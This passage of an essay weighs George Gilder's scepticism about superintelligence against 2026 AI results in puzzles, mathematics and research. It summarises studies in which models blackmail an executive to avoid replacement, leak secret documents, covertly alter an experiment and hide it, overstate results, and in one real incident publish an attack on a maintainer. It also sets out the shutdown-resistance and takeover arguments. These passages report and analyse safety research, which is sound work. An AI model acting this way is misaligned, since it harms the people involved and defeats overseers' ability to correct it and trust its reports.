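A more serious doubt is whether the models had already trained on ARC-style tasks. While working on one ARC task, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's number code for colours, though its instructions mentioned neither the test nor the code. The foundation took this as strong evidence that ARC material was well represented in the model's training data. The Decoder raised a similar suspicion about Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 only tied with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Fable 5. Gilder could fairly say that some of the rise in scores reflects training on previous human knowledge. But such training doesn't give a model the answers to hidden tasks, and a system built by Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on the hidden tasks in this year's ARC-AGI-2 contest,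 compared with 24% for the previous winner.

### The mathematics of 2026

Solving a puzzle that someone designed to be solvable falls short of creativity, which Gilder describes in his review as "measured by surprising anomalies rather than by voluminous averages". Open problems in mathematics are a better test of creativity because nobody knows the answer beforehand and others can check it afterwards. AI solved several famous open problems in 2026, with very different amounts of human help.

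In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, as it does for points on a suitably scaled square grid. The model showed that other arrangements produce more such pairs. People posed the question, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026).

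The October result concerned 3-SAT, a problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, with at most three variables in each condition, and the problem is to decide whether any assignment of values satisfies all of them. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments to try. The best earlier methods avoided trying them all, but still took time proportional to roughly 1.31ⁿ for n variables. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, some fixed growth rate of this kind was unavoidable. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) presented a method whose average growth in running time per variable shrinks towards zero as the formula gets longer. An internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's AI independently refuted the same hypothesis with a computer-checked proof.

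Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had a much larger part in proving the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Scientific American had earlier written that most serious mathematicians would never even try to make progress on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the day after its release.

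Anthropic has also described an earlier run on the same problem. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner, who mostly contributed encouragement, asked it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed each other's arguments. That run did not prove the hypothesis, but it produced a new lower bound, a partial result about the zeta function.

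The description "consensus engine" is inaccurate here. The models learned from what people had written, but a system that could only repeat the consensus would have assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as a great many computer science papers did. Models trained on past work produce candidates, nearly all of them useless, and checking picks out the rare one that is both new and correct.

The results also raise a problem for Gilder's November 2025 forecast that AI would produce surprising outcomes. In the same talk, as Mind Matters reported, he said that "creativity is measured by surprise", which together with the forecast suggests that AI will be creative. Crediting the surprises to the people using the tool works fairly well for the Riemann proof, since a mathematician guided much of the work, but no one guided the work on the core of the 3-SAT algorithm.

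### Is mathematics another game of Go?

Gilder's best reply would be that mathematics, like Go, is a closed system of symbols. A proof is made of symbols and is about symbols, so there is no gap between map and territory, and a proof checker can determine whether the proof is valid. Gilder leans toward this argument in his 2026 review. He grants AI its "prowess" in logic and mathematics, but argues that this prowess blinds it to the confusion of the actual world. He cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation, which he takes from Frey, that chess is easier for machines than a hike.

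With this reply, Gilder would have to give up his argument from Gödel that machines need a mind outside them. If mathematics is a closed system in which we should expect machines to win, Gödel's theorem does not stop them even in mathematics, the field it is about. The comparison with Go is also loose, because a Go player chooses among at most 361 points, whereas a proof may depend on a definition that nobody has thought of.

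The ARC Prize Foundation drew a more useful line in March 2026. It argued that current AI can automate work in any field where two conditions hold:

- The underlying model already knows enough about the field.
- The field gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct.

Mathematics meets both conditions, but so does much work that nobody would call a closed system. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. This work is much messier than Go, because a program has to cope with muddled requests, other people's code and servers that fail. But as in Go, the result can be checked fairly quickly, in this case by running the program or a set of tests. The foundation's second condition explains this success better than Gilder's distinction does, though it also partly supports his view, because building such tests is expensive and in many fields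 nobody knows how.

Feedback is slower in biology, where findings may need laboratory tests. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. The databases are records of real organisms, so the agents were searching the map. Only laboratory work can show what the enzymes do, and as of early October nobody knew. It is also unclear how much of the finding was Claude's. CNN, in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), quoted Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research in Copenhagen, as calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team there had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people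 had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. Until somebody settles these questions, the enzyme system is weak evidence for either side.

### AI research by AI

Gilder's scepticism holds up best on whether AI can do AI research. In a 2020 conversation with Gilder, Marks said that superintelligence would need "software that creates better software that creates better software", and that this takes a creativity beyond AI. Epoch AI has since tested something very like the first step. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked models to invent a method of training AI as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable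 5 achieved 2%.

The closed-system explanation doesn't fit these failures, because the models could get feedback by trying a training method and measuring the result, and they still did not find a good enough idea. This may be largely because each experiment takes far more resources than checking a line of proof, so they could not try as many ideas as they could with proofs. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

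Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished, so the agents could not have read them. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, but as in Epoch AI's findings, the agents executed the work competently and the research was poor.

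This matters more for the intelligence explosion than proving any theorem, because Good's argument requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines. A model that proves the Riemann hypothesis but recovers 15% of one human improvement to AI training does not yet meet that requirement. If it also misjudges its own results, it may base the next version on an improvement that doesn't exist. Faster coding can still speed up human researchers, but the pace of research then depends on the people who choose the ideas.

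Gilder, however, holds that software can't devise better software even in principle, and the 15% result is a small example of it doing so. Low scores also don't necessarily last. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the month it came out, and its successor scored 62.7% in September under the same standard conditions. AI may improve more slowly at research than at puzzle games, because companies can generate millions of practice puzzles but not millions of important discoveries. Epoch AI tried two newer models, which came closer to the human method without fully matching it, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are little evidence of an ability to invent. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release a fourth test in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as the application of known ones.

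## The charge of materialist superstition and the danger of deferring to AI

Gilder thinks so many clever people expect machines to surpass them because they have adopted a false religion. He had already called it "the materialist superstition" in *Life After Google*, writing that it "keeps the entire Google generation from understanding mind and creation", as Econlib quotes him. In the 2020 podcast that Mind Matters transcribed, he described it to Robert Marks as the belief that the universe is "flat" and contains only matter and physical law. He said that people who think the mind is a machine overlook that a Creator made human beings in his own image, "to be creative and conscious". In another episode that Mind Matters covered, he presented AI as the latest in a series of demotions for humanity. He said astronomers had moved the Earth from the centre to the fringe, and believers in the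 singularity now expected human beings to become unnecessary.

By the summer of 2026 Gilder was using the phrase differently. In his review of Frey's book, he defines the materialist superstition as "the belief that resources are finite and running out" and need experts to regulate them. He probably sees a connection between the two senses, since he holds that growth comes from discovery, and a mind that can create new ideas is not limited to a fixed stock of materials. But a person can hold one belief without the other, and only the older sense bears on superintelligence. Many people who believe in souls also worry about running out of oil, while Musk forecasts an age of abundance and so does not fit the 2026 definition.

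The religious comparison has some basis, since some enthusiasts have founded a church to worship a future AI god, as the Independent Institute's reviewer points out. But a belief can have religious motives and still be true. Johannes Kepler was looking for God's geometry when he worked out that planets move in ellipses. It is also odd for Gilder to use "religion" as an insult when he appeals to a Creator. He presumably means something closer to idolatry, the worship of a thing people made, which would fit his later warning about worshipping AI.

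### Does superintelligence depend on materialism?

Without the insult, the charge contains an argument:

1. Superintelligence is possible only if human minds are nothing but physical computation.
2. Human minds are more than that.
3. So superintelligence is impossible.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The Independent Institute's reviewer accepts something close to the first and calls it the crux of the debate. The reviewer says that if material forces alone produce minds, AGI is possible even if nobody can build it yet, and that otherwise it is impossible in principle. Gilder mostly asserts the second premise, but some philosophers have argued at length that consciousness is not physical, so we can suppose for now that it is true.

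David Chalmers, one of those philosophers, is known for the "hard problem" of consciousness, the question of why brain activity comes with any experience. He thinks physics cannot answer it. Yet in *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) defended a version of Good's argument. He could do so because he measured intelligence purely by what a system does. He wrote that a machine with superintelligent outputs will "have a transformative impact on the rest of the world" whether or not it is conscious. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, though he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

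Chalmers does accept that human-level AI might be impossible if something non-physical in the mind changes what the brain does and no machine can reproduce its effects. He sees little evidence for this, but doesn't regard the matter as settled. Gilder needs this strong kind of dualism, which is easier to challenge than the milder kind because it implies that people can do something machines never will. His main candidate was creativity, which is much harder to defend after the mathematical proofs of 2026.

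Chalmers also argues that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. He notes that someone could reply that evolution had supernatural help, which is roughly the Discovery Institute's doctrine of intelligent design. But even if a designer made the human mind, people might still build a machine that does the same work in another way, much as they built aeroplanes without settling who or what made birds. Turing went further in 1950, when he answered the objection that God gives souls only to humans. He thought the objection set a limit on God's power. He suggested that people who built thinking machines would be no more presumptuous than parents, since both would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

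A sceptic can also doubt the intelligence explosion without appealing to theology. Chalmers says the argument for it depends most on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how the thesis might fail, a 10% improvement leads to a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, those improvements never exceed about 21%, however many generations follow. A materialist could accept this objection, which suggests that Gilder is wrong to treat the dispute as one about materialism.

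Pope Leo XIV shares Gilder's belief that humans are made in God's image. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), an address to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October, he said that machines are tools, not persons. Quoting his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), he said that AI systems have no body, no experience, and no inner knowledge of love or responsibility. He opposed giving them legal personality, partly because anyone they harmed would then have to deal with an entity without a face.

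Gilder could have agreed with all of that, but Leo XIV did not conclude that people have nothing to fear from the machines. He said that a reliable system is better than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. He wanted humans to keep effective control over decisions about life, liberty and the use of force, and he urged states to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. He didn't predict superintelligence or a takeover, so his remarks don't support Hawking's or Musk's case. But they do show that somebody can deny that machines are persons and still worry about controlling them. Gary Marcus, who was in the audience, disagrees with the Pope about what a mind is, because he thinks that the brain is a computer. He still wanted the same things done, and Marcus (2026), in *Report from the Vatican*, fully endorsed the Pope's five main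 points.

### Whether a takeover needs a mind

Gilder told Marks in 2020 that AI "can do jobs that human beings define" but poses no threat to human minds. The usual argument that AI could take over starts with such a job. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made it in *Human Compatible* (2019).

Suppose a company tells a planning program to keep a factory's output as high as possible. The program scores each plan by the output it forecasts and picks the plan with the highest score. A plan that lets engineers switch the program off at noon scores low if output would then fall. A plan that keeps the program running scores higher, and one that also secures more electricity, money and computing power may score higher still. The same comparison would apply if the job were curing a disease or fetching coffee.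 As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The program needs only to forecast well and have the relevant actions available, so it can resist being switched off without a fear of death or an inner life.

There are exceptions. A program with a five-second task gains little from staying on, and developers can try to make accepting shutdown part of the goal. The argument also shows only what would help a system, so researchers have to test whether a real one will work this out or act on it against its training.

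### Blackmail in a simulated office

The best-known test is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which gave 16 models from several companies the role of an email agent at a fictional firm. In the main version, the researchers told the model to promote American interests. The model then read emails showing that the firm was moving towards a more global approach, that an executive would replace the model later that day with one that shared the new approach, and that the executive was having an affair. The researchers ran this scenario 100 times per model and counted how often the model tried to blackmail him.

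They also varied the two pressures separately. In one version, the firm planned to replace the model, but the model had no assigned goal and the replacement had the same priorities. In another, nobody threatened the model, but the firm's plans conflicted with its goal and it had a chance to leak secret documents to a rival. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Blackmail, both pressures | Blackmail, replacement only | Leaking, goal conflict only |
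|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

With neither pressure, no model blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked documents, in a single run. So the models were not simply using whatever secrets they found. The leaking didn't depend on one particular goal either. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 eight goals, in four opposing pairs, and it leaked documents under all of them, at rates from 2% to 84%. Telling it not to use personal affairs as leverage cut blackmail from 96% to 37%, a large reduction but still a high rate after an explicit order.

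These figures support Bostrom and Russell less neatly than they appear to. GPT-4.1's behavior fit their argument. It often resorted to blackmail when its replacement would work against its goal, and never when the replacement had the same priorities. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 86% of the time even when the replacement shared its priorities, although being replaced would not have hindered any goal it had been given, so something other than careful pursuit of a goal was involved. Anthropic found a mixture of reasons in the models' written reasoning, including distrust of the executive and bare statements that self-preservation mattered.

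A sceptic might say the models behaved this way because they had read a lot of science fiction. The company's own researchers now largely agree. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude 4's safety training had mostly covered ordinary conversations. When the model faced an unfamiliar situation as an agent, it seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and done what an AI in such a story would do. To test this, the researchers trained a model on documents about the values they wanted it to have and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

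This fits well with Gilder's description of AI as "pattern recognition" from the past. It is less reassuring, because a model that acts out a villain's part with access to a real email account sends its victim a real threat. The explanation makes the problem look more fixable than Bostrom and Russell's argument would suggest, since developers can change the training data, and The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since October 2025 had scored zero on the test. But a low score can be misleading, because developers had trained the first of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the test. They had done the same with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out shortly before it and almost never resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training.

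The other common reply, that the scenarios were contrived, is correct. The researchers deliberately closed off every harmless option and placed the incriminating emails where the model could hardly miss them. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was being tested, it resorted to blackmail in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested and 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real. That makes it hard to dismiss the results as behaviour put on for a test, though what a model writes about its beliefs does not always reliably show what drives its behaviour.

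In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in more recent models. In one simulation, they asked a research agent to carry out an experiment that it had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs, though most of them sometimes interfered openly. These results don't estimate how often such interference happens in practice, because the researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The researchers also describe a real incident in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code.

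The experiments undermine the idea that a system has to be conscious, or creative in Gilder's sense, before it can work against the people who use it. But a program that embarrasses a volunteer is a long way from one that could defeat organised human opposition and take over. Whether AI will get that far depends on its future abilities.

### "Worship it and defer to it"

Gilder does see a danger in people worshipping AI and deferring to its answers, as he told Gain in 2023. He said they come to think their own perception no longer matters because AI supposedly has all the answers, when those answers are only patterns from the past. He had given another reason for worry in 2020, in a passage of *Gaming AI* that Mind Matters quotes. He argues there that machine learning "converges on a single interpretation" of the data, so its slight errors spread everywhere, whereas "mistakes are limited"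 when many people interpret the world separately and check each other. He similarly told Marks that ever bigger trading computers would lead to sudden panics in finance.

A calculation supports this argument. If 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. This is an example of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If all 101 instead accept the answer of the same machine, which is right 90% of the time, each person becomes far more reliable, but the majority is right only 90% of the time. Deference can therefore make a group less accurate even when the machine is more accurate than every individual in it, so this argument doesn't depend on Gilder's claim that computers can't think.

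People's mistakes are not independent, and investors panicked together long before they had computers. There are also many AI models, not just one, but they make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Asking a second model is therefore a weaker check than it seems.

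There is also evidence that people defer to AI. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported doing less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported doing more. The survey relied on self-reports, and it can't establish whether trust in AI causes people to think less or whether people trust AI with work that needs little thought.

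In three experiments for *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, along with an AI assistant they could consult, and secretly controlled whether the assistant was right. In the first experiment, people with the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than people without one when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Many of them must have accepted wrong answers that they would have avoided by working alone.

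On those figures, though, the assistant would raise average scores if it was right more than 37.5% of the time. For someone who only wants the answer, deferring to a good system is often sensible, as it is with a calculator. Gilder is more persuasive about the collective harm when people share the same errors and fewer of them are able to notice.

### Losing control by handing it over

Deference to AI and AI takeover each make the other more likely, though Gilder presents only deference as a real danger. In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini reported the altered experiment as a success. The alteration came to light only because the project leader pointedly asked whether anyone had changed anything. A leader used to accepting the agent's reports would have had no reason to ask.

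*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control even if no AI system works against them. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems do more of the work, that dependence weakens. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't, and a state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to please its voters. Each change makes the next one easier, and people may lose the influence they would need to reverse these changes.

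Gilder's colleague Andrew McDiarmid has come close to this. "Will AI Overtake Humans? Only If We Let It", his 2022 article that Mind Matters republished, rejected the singularity but warned about our growing dependence on technology that spares us the burden of thinking.

Kulveit and colleagues would say that "letting it" doesn't have to involve a mistake about what AI is. A manager may know that a program has no wisdom and still hand decisions to it because a competitor already has. Gilder would more likely dispute the economics. He believes that technology makes people more employable, and if human work stays indispensable, people keep much of the influence that comes with it. But he also told Gain that companies were doing more "with fewer and fewer people", and he welcomed this as "an enhancement of human liberty". It may enhance the liberty of the entrepreneurs who remain, but Kulveit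 and colleagues are worried about everybody else.

If competition is the problem, clearer thinking about machines won't be enough. In his October address, Leo XIV said that people already know many of the right principles and now need institutions to apply them, with shared standards, independent supervision and a way to challenge decisions about how AI is developed and used.
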